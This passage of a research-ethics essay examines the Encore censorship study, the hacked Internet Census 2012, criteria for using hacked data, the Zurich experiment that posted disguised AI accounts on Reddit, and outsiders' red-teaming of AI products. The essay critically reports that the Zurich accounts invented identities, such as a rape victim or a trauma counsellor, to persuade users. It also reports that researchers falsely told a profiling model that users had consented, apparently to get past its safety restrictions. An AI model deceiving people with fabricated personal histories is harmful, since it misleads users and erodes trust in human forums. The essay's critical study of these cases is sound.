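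The claim about risk leaves out what visitors know about their own circumstances. A visitor whose brother is in prison for his politics has good reason to refuse, and the researchers can't identify her. Asking visitors would let those in most danger leave, which lowers the total risk even if it does nothing for those who stay. Deniability has some value, but as Narayanan and Zevenbergen observe, it may not protect anyone in a country without fair trials.

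The claim about numbers is stronger, though it depends on what one wants to measure. Under the researchers' own test, three failures in three attempts would be enough to count a site as blocked, because that would happen by chance only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Three informed volunteers could therefore detect a site that is blocked throughout a country. They could not show whether the blocking varied between internet providers or changed from week to week, and three bad connections would mislead them. Large numbers help with these problems, so losing participants by asking for consent would weaken the study.

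### The statement on Encore's first page

SIGCOMM's committee accepted the paper in 2015 after a heated debate and printed a statement above the abstract. The committee said it "endorses neither the use of the experimental techniques" nor the experiments. It proposed that future guidelines forbid experiments that expose users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without their informed consent. According to *Bit by Bit*, SIGCOMM had never attached such a statement before.

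The statement appeared with the paper from the start, so every reader would see it, whereas the expression of concern about the Facebook study was added later. Luna considers the option of publishing a study with an explicit condemnation, and the statement came close to that, but the committee did not call the experiments wrong. Burnett and Feamster's discussion of the risks was also much franker than the Facebook paper's claim that its users had consented.

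The conference committee's explanation for accepting the paper was weaker. It said it would have rejected the paper without review if the researchers had not consulted their universities' ethics committees, but they had, and those committees "did not flag the research as unethical". The ethics committees at Georgia Tech and Princeton had declined to review Encore because it did not study human subjects. Neither had found it ethical or formally weighed the danger to a visitor in Iran. Minnesota's committee made the same kind of decision about the Linux patches. In both cases, a conference treated a decision that the research was outside an ethics committee's remit as a form of approval.

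A better reason for accepting Encore was that the published measurements carried little risk. The Linux paper deceived its subjects directly, could have used a safer method, and did not support its own claims. It was reasonable to treat the two papers differently, even though Encore could conceivably have caused much worse harm than a bug in Linux.

But the incentive argument applies unusually to Encore because its main contribution was a technique. Other researchers could learn from the paper how to measure censorship through people who had not agreed to help, and some might choose more sensitive targets. This is presumably why the committee refused to endorse the technique as well as the experiments. The researchers could have demonstrated much of the technique on dummy sites built to imitate different kinds of blocking. They did send about 30% of visitors' browsers to such sites. A paper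 based only on those tests would have been less impressive, but no visitor's browser would have contacted a site that the visitor's government disliked.

There is some evidence of imitation, but publication did not cause it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen describe a Princeton thesis from June 2015 that delivered similar measurements through online advertisements, which can reach people in a chosen country without a website owner's help. The thesis appeared two months before the SIGCOMM conference, so a rejection would have come too late to discourage it.

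The statement's effect on later practice is hard to determine. It led to more debate, and the conference's organisers arranged a workshop on ethics, which Burnett and Feamster had encouraged. Yet two years later Thomas and colleagues found that few papers using illicitly obtained data had an ethics section, and in 2020 the Linux paper passed peer review at another conference. Networking and security researchers overlap, but the statement evidently did not reach every review committee.

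### A census made with hijacked devices

The third case began in 2012, when an anonymous person took over about 420,000 devices, such as home routers, that still had their default passwords. The person used them to scan the internet's entire main address system, to see which addresses were in use and what was running on them. In March 2013 the person put the results straight online, where nobody could reject the paper, with about nine terabytes of raw records that anyone could use for free. Taking over the devices was a crime in most countries, and no ethics committee would have allowed it.

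Researchers first had to find out whether the scan had really happened. The Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA) monitors a large block of unused addresses, where any incoming traffic is suspicious. CAIDA's *Carna Botnet Scans* reports a surge of probes there between April and September 2012 that matched the published records. However, the records wrongly listed many of the unused addresses as active, probably because equipment between the hijacked devices and their targets had answered instead. The centre estimated that this problem could affect about 3% of the records. It checked the records without hijacking any devices, much as Pozos compared the non-fatal Dachau data with records of rescued pilots.

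Other researchers disagreed about how far they could use the data. Thomas and colleagues describe a blog post from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that explained how to use the data, reasoning that they did not seem to include personal information or state secrets. Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann analysed the data, found many technical faults, and concluded that the scan had been unethical because it contributed nothing technically. They gave no opinion on whether others could ethically use the results, although they had used them in their own analysis. Their analysis, however, gave other researchers a reason not to use the data, as Berger's review had done for the Dachau records.

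For most purposes, researchers did not need the census because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, they could scan the internet legally and more accurately themselves. The data therefore failed the last-resort condition in 2013. That may change, since nobody can go back and scan the internet of 2012. A historian might one day have no other source, though the errors would still limit what she could learn. The condition thus seems to imply that benefiting from a wrong can become more acceptable merely because time has passed, which is strange. This is easier to accept here than for the transplant papers, because using the census in 2040 would be unlikely to encourage anyone to hijack a router.

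Dittrich, Karir and Carpenter (2014) raise a more worrying incentive in *An ethical examination of the Internet Census 2012 dataset*. They ask whether a community that fails to condemn such experiments encourages outsiders to break the law and produce data that academics may not collect themselves. Grimmelmann describes similar laundering, with a company as the outsider instead of a criminal. An anonymous hacker has no career incentive, because he cannot list a citation on a job application. But this one released the data "for further study", which suggests that he wanted scientists to use it and that their doing so would reward him.

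The most urgent problem the census revealed was that strangers could easily take over hundreds of thousands of devices, and refusing to use the data would not have solved it. Two researchers, Malécot and Inoue, realised that their own monitoring records contained the addresses of the hijacked devices, and they kept the addresses confidential while they looked for an ethical way to handle them. In 2016 criminals used the same weakness to build Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices. Thomas and colleagues write that security researchers had failed to deal with the risks the census had demonstrated. Warning manufacturers to stop shipping devices with a shared password would have been possible without using the nine terabytes of data.

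### A default against hacked data

The census became one of many illicit datasets available to researchers. Thomas and colleagues examined more than 20 studies that used such data, including stolen passwords and the records of criminal forums, and found that none had obtained informed consent. Some researchers argued that the data were already public and that attackers had them anyway. Others added that earlier studies had used the same data. Public availability is relevant because one more careful reader may do no further harm. Citing earlier studies is a much worse argument, because those studies might have been wrong too, and it lets a questionable practice become normal without anyone defending it.

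Ienca and Vayena (2021) propose a stricter approach in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* According to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, they hold that research with hacked data is unethical by default because it violates the consent and privacy of the people the data came from. A formal ethics review can override this default if it finds that the benefits outweigh the risks.

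They set six criteria for such an exception. The project must offer high scientific and social benefit without adding to the risk that the hack already created for people in the data. The data must be unique, so that researchers cannot reach their goal another way. Researchers must respect people's consent where possible, record where and how the data was obtained, and protect privacy by anonymising even what is already public. An ethics committee must also approve the project, although research on public data does not usually need this.

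These criteria are less demanding than the American Medical Association's, which require that lives would certainly be lost without the data. A less demanding standard seems right for most hacked data, because a leak of email addresses is not comparable to the Nazi experiments. But when asked about the concentration camps in ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*, Ienca suggests that the criteria could in principle apply to other data from clearly wrong sources. For data from the camps, a "high" benefit seems too low a threshold.

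The uniqueness criterion decides many cases. Thomas and colleagues describe two researchers, Poor and Davidson, who wanted to use data stolen from Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers. They decided not to, partly because they might see private messages and lend legitimacy to the theft, and partly because they could get the information they needed from the site's public pages.

Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, reached the opposite conclusion about Iron March and Gab, two sites popular with violent far-right extremists. The researchers wanted to find patterns of online behaviour that precede real attacks. Iron March members had written with little fear of being watched, and the Gab data included private posts as well as public ones, so the researchers could not have collected similar material elsewhere. An Australian university's ethics committee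 approved the project. The researchers planned to study patterns across the data and avoid identifying anyone.

The researchers did not ask the sites' users for consent. Asking would have required identifying the people behind thousands of accounts, which could distress those who had since left the movement and expose the researchers to harassment. They add that extremists would be unlikely to agree to research that undermines their aims. SIGCOMM's committee made a similar prediction about Encore, that most people living under censorship would probably refuse, but counted it against the study. The two judgments are compatible if it matters why people would refuse. Someone who fears arrest for a web request she never meant to make has a complaint that a person planning violence does not. But not everyone on an extremist site plans violence, so the prediction that users would refuse is a weaker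 reason for not seeking consent than the danger of identifying them.

The criteria address the incentive argument only indirectly. Ienca thinks openness about a dataset's origin should also keep other scientists from feeling they have to steal data themselves. It might, but a hacker who hopes for scientific attention would welcome a published account of the theft. An ethics committee could ask whether approving a project would encourage more hacking, though none of the six criteria requires it to.

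Waldek's group shows that at least one university has put the criteria into practice. *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, from the University of Wolverhampton, likewise turns the work of Thomas and colleagues into guidance for the university's staff. But Waldek and colleagues report that Australia's national statement on research ethics still does not mention hacked data, and that the main guidelines for internet researchers contain only a statement that the subject needs more thought.

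Ienca and Vayena wrote their criteria for people who find data that someone else has taken. The Minnesota researchers deceived the maintainers themselves, and the team behind the programme chair's chatbot paper deceived the forum's members. Both teams are much more directly responsible for the wrong, and they have more to gain from publication than an anonymous hacker does. If a different team asked to reanalyse the chatbot data, the criteria would be a reasonable guide, but the request would probably fail the uniqueness test because volunteers could replace the forum's members.

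## The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a real experiment very similar to the one in the programme chair's invented paper. From November 2024 to March 2025, they put disguised AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum to see whether the accounts could change people's minds. They defended the deception by arguing that no study of consenting volunteers could have produced the same findings. If they were right, their findings might pass the uniqueness test that the chair's paper would probably fail.

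### How the accounts worked

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, had almost four million users. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes her mind, even partly, she awards its writer a "delta", which members regard as an honour. Deltas gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Software picked out new posts that an AI could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, so that the reply could exploit these guesses. In the community-aligned condition,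 the reply came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. An account that looked human then posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes.

Some of the replies included invented personal histories. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said that one of them had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently considered it harmless to tell a stranger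 a false story of being raped at 15.

The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", in instructions printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, think they did this to get around the model's safety restrictions. Whatever their purpose, the researchers clearly knew that consent was the obvious thing to ask about.

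A Zurich ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies in a project on political polarisation. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell participants about the experiment until it was over, and they later admitted to the moderators that they had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. Their draft mentions the committee's approval but not its advice.

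According to the moderators, the committee had authorized values-based arguments, and the researchers switched to personalized ones without asking it again. So the experiment seems to have had all four defects that an unauthorized or deceptive study can have.

### What the draft reported

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them. They compared the AI's replies with ordinary members' direct replies to posts.

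| Comments | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| AI, generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| AI, community-aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human members | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The draft concludes that language models can surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". It reports that the personalised replies did better than about 99% of regular commenters and 98% of "experts", who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

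Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference. If the 478 posts were split about evenly among the three conditions, the personalised replies earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27. With numbers this small, the true effect of profiling could be anything from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about nine. The researchers searched the histories of probably more than 300 people, but their sample was too small to show whether profiling made replies more persuasive.

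The comparison with human members has other problems. The researchers dropped 583 posts, or 55% of the total, because someone had deleted the post after the AI replied. People who regret a post, or never engage with the replies, are probably more likely to delete it and less likely to award a delta, so dropping such posts would inflate the AI's success rate. If the AI had earned no deltas on the dropped posts, its overall success rate would fall from about 15% to just under 7%, which is still more than twice the human rate. But the human rate might need the same correction, and the researchers do not say in the draft how they treated deleted posts when they calculated it.

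The researchers also did not assign posts at random to humans and to the AI. Members comment on whatever they like, often in a hurry, whereas the AI answered posts from a filtered set, and each of its replies was the best of 16 drafts. Admittedly, an AI's ability to write 16 drafts in a minute is part of what makes it dangerous. The researchers also found that the result held after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, and their comparison with experts partly addresses the concern that members write in a hurry. But a proper test would randomly assign each post to either an AI or a skilled human.

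The AI's invented lives are a more serious problem. The AI could claim to have worked in a shelter, which an honest member without that experience could not do. The draft's results therefore don't show how much of the AI's success came from skill in argument and how much from willingness to lie, and a human who lied as freely might also have won many more deltas. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers did not control for trolls, other bots or the way the forum's reward system works, so an AI may sometimes have been persuading another AI.

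The comparison among the three AI conditions is sounder because each post received its treatment at random. It suggests that imitating comments that had succeeded made the replies about half as persuasive, though the draft became famous for a different result.

### How many comments and accounts

Published reports disagree about how many accounts the experiment used. The researchers launched 34, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), but Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks. The moderators' public list includes only the other 13. The shadow bans also weaken the draft's claim that its accounts blended in, because Reddit's own systems hid most of them, even if members never suspected an AI.

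Sources differ on the number of comments. The moderators put it at about 1,700, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. The archive that Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* has 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers told the forum that the 13 accounts made 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined rate, since it gives 1,200 to 1,800 posts over four months, whereas that rate per account would give more than 15,000.

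Multiple comments on the same post can explain very little of the gap between the draft's figure of 1,061 and the archive's 1,532 comments, because the archived comments come from 1,515 different threads. Reddit had probably hidden some of the extra comments, since the archive includes at least 20 of the shadow-banned accounts, and nobody could award a delta to a comment they could not see. The archive also covers five Reddit communities, so a few comments may come from outside the forum. The draft describes the experiment as "still ongoing", so its count may have stopped before the experiment ended.

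The delta counts do not quite match either. Jaidka and Ahmed mention public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. If these were the 13 surviving accounts, they earned 78 to 156 deltas in total, but the 478 analysed posts account for only about 70. The dropped posts therefore probably included some successes, which would make the 7% figure too low. None of these gaps suggests fraud, but a careful reviewer would have made the researchers explain them.

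### Harm to a community

Most members never interacted with the accounts, which posted at most 15 comments a day in a forum that received about 7,000. If an experiment can wrong only the people it interacts with, this one wronged perhaps 1,500 of the forum's nearly four million members.

The moderators thought this left out the main victim, the community itself. "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals," they wrote. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. She asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. A member who now suspects every moving story of being fake is worse off, even if no AI ever replied to her. One moderator, Logan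 MacGregor, told The Washington Post that he had joined after leaving most other social media, and had found "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas".

Even if every member whose post the accounts answered had consented, the thousands of others who read those threads would still have taken the false testimony for real. Some would have been misled about what a black man thinks about Black Lives Matter, which is also unfair to black men. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says the researchers wronged the groups that the AI impersonated, the forum, and other scientists, who may now find it harder to win people's trust.

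It is a weak defence to blame the forum's loss of trust on the announcement rather than the experiment, because this implies that the better the researchers hid the experiment, the less wrong it was. A better defence is that the trust was already misplaced, because other people were surely running undisclosed bots too. This argument has some merit, and members are safer if they know about such bots. But the researchers could have warned them about disguised AI without adding more of it to the forum.

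Harm to a community can count against a study even when the researchers don't interact with its members. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval for a paper based on Reddit posts but retracted it after extensive complaints. The lead author, Minna Lyons, said they were sorry that the work had "caused distress to the community in question".

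Distress alone cannot be enough to rule out a study, or no one could study a group that dislikes criticism. The extremists on Iron March would have been distressed too. The r/ChangeMyView case is different because the researchers damaged what members valued and broke a rule that existed to protect it. Nobody can consent for four million people, but the moderators could at least have said what the forum would tolerate. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They also said they would have refused this study, which may be why the researchers did not ask for permission.

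### The dispute over publication

After the experiment, in March 2025, the researchers wrote to the moderators and offered to debrief the forum. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that the moderators asked them to apologise and not to publish, and that the researchers refused. The moderators complained to the university and, on 26 April, told the forum's members what had happened.

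The moderators objected to publication mainly because of the incentives it would create. They wrote that it "would dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers", and that researchers who violate communities should expect to lose the paper. They also thought the study was badly designed and showed nothing new, which is a different kind of objection. If the study showed nothing new, publishing it would have been of little use, and a good journal might have rejected it without considering the ethics. But the moderators added that even a well-designed study of this kind would be unethical, so their case did not depend on the quality of this one.

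The university's ethics commission disagreed, arguing that the project produced important insights at minimal risk and that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights". This is the wrong comparison, because the members had already been exposed to whatever risk there was, and publication would hardly increase it. The relevant harm is what later researchers might do if they see this team rewarded, and the passage the moderators quoted doesn't address this. The commission also pointed out that it had no legal power to stop the researchers from publishing.

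On 28 April Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within two days the university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. They later gave a "full and deeply felt apology", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. A month after the moderators' announcement, Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the decision not to publish still stood.

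Outsiders cannot tell what changed the researchers' minds. They had resisted the moderators' argument for more than a month, then gave in when a large company threatened them. One of them also told a colleague that they were receiving "dozens of death threats", which nobody should have to face over a research paper. Apparently no journal had to decide whether to publish the work, so this was not a case of a journal enforcing an ethical rule. As in the Linux case, much of the pressure came from people outside academic publishing.

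Official sanctions seem to have been mild. The commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning before the affair became public, and it promised stricter review, including consultation with online communities. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project when it ran. It therefore held the researchers responsible, not itself. It is odd that the university disowned the study after warning the investigator over it and defending the value of its results.

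Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but had not opened a formal investigation and first had to establish whether the university or individuals had run the experiment. The university began an internal inquiry, but its outcome and that of Reddit's demands do not seem to have become public. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit improved its tools for detecting such accounts, so the platform acted on the experiment without any publication.

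### Whether volunteers could have replaced the members

The researchers argued that earlier studies had tested people in artificial settings, often for money, and that consenting subjects cannot show how people behave when "unaware of persuasive attempts". Some propaganda does reach people who are unaware in this way, but members of r/ChangeMyView post there so that strangers will try to persuade them. They were unaware only that they were in an experiment and that some of the strangers were machines, and researchers can conceal the use of machines from volunteers too.

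Another team was doing so at the time. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment run on 10 February 2025, while the Zurich accounts were still posting, in which humans and AI models tried to influence people taking a quiz. The participants gave informed consent beforehand and learned afterwards whether their persuader had been a person or an AI, and what the correct answers were. However, people may give up a factual answer in a quiz more easily than a conviction in a political argument.

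*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) comes closer. In four experiments, volunteers held a written conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Software randomly assigned each volunteer on arrival, and the human persuaders were online at the same time as the models. The AI was more persuasive in this comparison, which the Zurich draft lacked. But the volunteers knew they were in a study, so the result cannot show how they would have responded to the same arguments from a stranger on their own forum.

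The moderators' preferred example was a test by OpenAI, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's debates. According to Alpert and Adams, the company recruited people to evaluate the replies and did not post any to the forum, so no member was at risk of being deceived. One objection is that members had not individually agreed to have their arguments used to test a company's product, but reading what someone has already published is much less intrusive than lying to them. The test's main limitation is that the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked, and the person whose opinion it was meant to change never saw it.

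Researchers have also studied dangerous kinds of persuasion with participants' consent. Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) agreed to take part after being warned that some of the information might be inaccurate. They knew they were talking to an AI, and everyone it had pushed towards a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving. The Zurich accounts argued that a well-known 9/11 conspiracy theory had some merit, and readers who believed them got no such correction at the time. But a study that must correct its participants before they leave cannot show how long a false belief would last uncorrected.

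Researchers can even keep Reddit as the setting. For *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, researchers recruited 520 Americans to discuss political issues in six private Reddit communities. The study examined why some people talk and others stay silent, but another team could use the same design with disguised AI accounts among members who had agreed to it. Some studies of AI in debates don't need a disguise. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), which the University of Zurich partly funded, a bot widened a discussion even when people knew it was an AI.

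The Zurich researchers were nevertheless right that artificial settings can mislead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large set of survey experiments with consenting participants, found that long conversations full of information shifted political attitudes most, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether people would sit through them outside a survey. The best evidence on this came in November 2026.

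For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

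Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, the hidden persuasion would shift 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%. The hidden effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the users whom the chatbot was meant to persuade never saw the policy mentioned. But the estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users of the persuasive chatbot also found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

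This experiment supports the Zurich researchers' worry about realism but not the conclusion they drew from it. A study in an ordinary setting gave a very different result from a survey, even though participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive information. Only the topic and timing had to be kept secret from them. The experiment also suggests that a more realistic study would not necessarily have made AI look more dangerous.

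Velez and colleagues only partly replaced the Reddit experiment. They studied a familiar assistant that slipped in a remark, whereas a disguised account on r/ChangeMyView answers someone who has asked for a counterargument. People on the forum receive the message almost by definition, so the effect there could well be larger. The study also appeared 18 months after the Zurich researchers gave up on publication, though little suggests that the lack of the draft harmed anyone in the meantime.

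The remaining knowledge is mostly about whether the members of a real forum notice AI accounts among them, and how fast the platform does. This is hard to learn from volunteers who expect an AI. Reddit could have tested its own defences with the moderators' agreement, much as Linux's leaders could have approved a few flawed patches, though the moderators might have refused. Volunteers were an adequate replacement for forum members in testing the draft's main claim, that AI argues more persuasively than people. In the earlier formula, *r* was close to 1, so even a modest risk of imitation was a good reason not to publish.

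### What the released comments revealed

The findings remained available despite the decision not to publish. The researchers closed public access to their draft by 30 April 2025, but Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy and linked to it. The moderators had left the AI comments on the forum "because you have a right to know". After Reddit banned the accounts, it authorised the moderators to release an archive.

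Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of that archive was accepted for PoliticalNLP, a 2026 workshop on computational analysis of politics. They used a language model to label the tactics in each comment. In 43% of the comments the AI claimed an identity or personal history, and in 46% it referred to somebody else's identity. About three-quarters appealed to outside sources such as laws or studies, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the AI had to invent. Many comments also contained cues that can encourage hasty judgments. For example, 44% used one vivid case to suggest that something is common.

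Some of these figures sound worse than they are. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments, but the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post. Their examples of "identity targeting" include a comment that mentions teenagers and another that mentions American tourists, and neither was necessarily about the person reading it. They say human members rely on authority less and disagree less often than the AI did, but they take this from earlier studies and did not compare the AI with humans in the same threads. They also call confirmation bias especially common, though it ranks fifth of eight biases in their table.

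Two human raters checked the labels for these biases and largely agreed with them. However, Jaidka and Ahmed tested the model on the same 400 examples they had used to revise its instructions, and they acknowledge that it would probably do less well on new ones.

The most important gaps came from the archive, which does not record which model wrote a comment or which of the three conditions it belonged to. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore could not find out whether profiling made the AI more likely to claim a convenient identity. They also studied only what the AI wrote, not which comments earned deltas, so their paper can show that false personal stories were common but not that they persuaded people.

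In their ethics statement, they acknowledge the data's controversial origin and argue that ignoring such episodes "does not mitigate risk". They want future guidelines to consider consulting communities and to prohibit impersonation in places meant for serious debate. They considered their work exempt from ethics review because they studied machine-written posts and used no information that identified anyone. This reasoning is mostly right, but the AI tailored some of these comments to particular people after guessing their age, ethnicity and politics, so a comment can reveal something about the person it was written for.

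Their use of the material is still much easier to defend than the original study, because they deceived nobody and their work brings the anonymous researchers little credit. The moderators, who spoke for the forum as well as anyone could, had also chosen to make the comments public. Nobody could get such permission from the prisoners who died at Dachau. The moderators were consistent in opposing one paper and making the other possible, since they objected to rewarding the researchers and wanted members to know what the accounts had done.

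### What non-publication withheld, and from whom

The draft's main result was public. Newspapers reported it, the draft remained online, and Jaidka and Ahmed relied on its description of the method. Not formally publishing the draft mostly kept others from checking the result. They lacked the raw data, the reasons for the missing posts, and the calculation of the human baseline, and no reviewer had the power to demand them. The Atlantic wrote that the accuracy of the researchers' verdict "will probably never be fully assessed".

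A study can get that scrutiny even after publication. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* describes how the researchers behind a well-known experiment with consenting participants reported an inconsistency between their paper and their published analysis. They gave the journal *Science* their raw data and a corrected analysis, which they said produced much the same results. The journal warned readers while it evaluated the data and the new analysis. Readers of the Zurich draft have no comparable way to learn which of its numbers are wrong.

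Non-publication was also an uneven punishment. The researchers lost a paper that might have helped their careers, as the incentive argument requires. But the university and the moderators kept their names private, understandably given the threats, so a future employer or ethics committee may never connect them with the experiment. Other scientists lost the data, though they had done nothing wrong. The members whom the AI profiled lost the chance to read a full account of what the researchers had inferred about them and what happened to that information.

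A repository like the one Bülow and his co-authors propose would have distributed these burdens better. The researchers could have deposited a list showing the condition, model and outcome for each comment, without the inferred profiles, and the moderators could have released it with the archive. Jaidka and Ahmed could then have tested whether invented experiences persuaded people, and the researchers would still have gained no publication from the study.

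## Testing AI companies' products without their permission

The Zurich researchers deceived members of a forum who had done nothing to invite study. Red-teaming a company's AI product without its consent may deceive nobody, but the company may still close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

### The bans on Reid Southen

In late 2023 Reid Southen, an artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*, tested a new version of Midjourney, a subscription service that makes images from written prompts. He found that short prompts about well-known films produced near copies of their frames. The psychologist Gary Marcus joined him, and in January 2024 they published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which reports hundreds of recognisable characters from two weeks of testing. Some appeared even when the prompt named neither the film nor the character, so a customer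 could copy a studio's work without meaning to.

Other users reproduced the copying within two days, which is good evidence that it was real. But the pair were looking for copies, so they could not tell how often ordinary customers got them. They compare such examples to existence proofs in mathematics, which show that something exists but not how common it is.

Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and did not refund his subscription. Marcus wrote at the time that the company had also wiped Southen's history. Southen opened more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney repeatedly banned those too.

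Marcus and Southen think Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. They infer this mainly from the timing, though a service might ban any account that produced hundreds of apparent copies. However, another critic, an artist named Boucher, also lost his account. The Daily Dot reports that he had found a loophole in Midjourney by accident. He said the company permanently deleted his account less than a day after a news article about the loophole.

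It is unclear whether Southen had broken any rule. In its terms, Midjourney already threatened users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money. Just before Christmas, it apparently added a clause threatening legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to "try to violate" such rights. Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements* confirms the change but gives no reason for it. Southen was trying to show that the service copied films, which is different from trying to infringe the studios' rights, but a company that wanted to ban a critic could easily read the clause to cover what he did.

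The studios later relied on tests like his. Disney sued Midjourney in 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison points out that examples of allegedly infringing images fill most of the 110-page complaint. If testing for copies required authorisation, Disney would have needed Midjourney's permission to collect evidence against it.

### Company terms in 2026

Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) still include the clause about intellectual property, and let the company ban a user "at any time, and for any reason". They allow only one account per user, so opening new accounts after a ban, as Southen did, would now violate the terms. They make no exception for research.

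OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, make no such exception either, although users can appeal a suspension. They forbid users from bypassing safety measures or extracting the model's answers automatically. But testers have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works, and measuring how often it fails takes many attempts, which usually means writing a script. Taken literally, these two rules forbid much of the most useful safety testing.

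*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, and often counted breaching safeguards or getting round a ban as abuse. But the terms differed greatly in detail, and many were so vague that researchers had to guess what a company would accept. Companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, so a study that complies at the start could break the rules before it ends.

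Some researchers respond by avoiding risky subjects. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, including Southen, reported that they knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. In their experience, OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, but researchers still had an incentive to study milder failures because losing an account could stop their other work. These impressions come from informal conversations among people who did such research. They leave out anyone the rules had deterred altogether, so the group could not estimate how much research the rules prevented.

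The group also found that testers concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and run without an account. This could distort what the public knows about AI risks. A company that bans testers may look safer than its competitors only because fewer outsiders have examined its product.

### Who is wronged by a breach

Southen paid for his subscriptions, so even if he broke Midjourney's terms, he took little from the company. Midjourney may have lost customers, or become easier to sue, but only because people learned the truth about its product. A diner who truthfully reports that a restaurant's soup made her ill causes the restaurant a similar loss, but she does not wrong its owner, even if the menu forbids reviews.

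A breach can do much more harm to other users. In March 2024 Midjourney went down for about a day, and the company blamed automated accounts it linked to an employee of its rival Stability AI, according to Shotkit's *Rampant Scraper Midjourney Bans Rival AI Firm For Scraping MJ Images*. A researcher who overloaded the service this way would wrong thousands of customers, even if her research question was good. A tester who reads other customers' conversations also wrongs those customers, and probably the company, because it promised to keep the conversations private.

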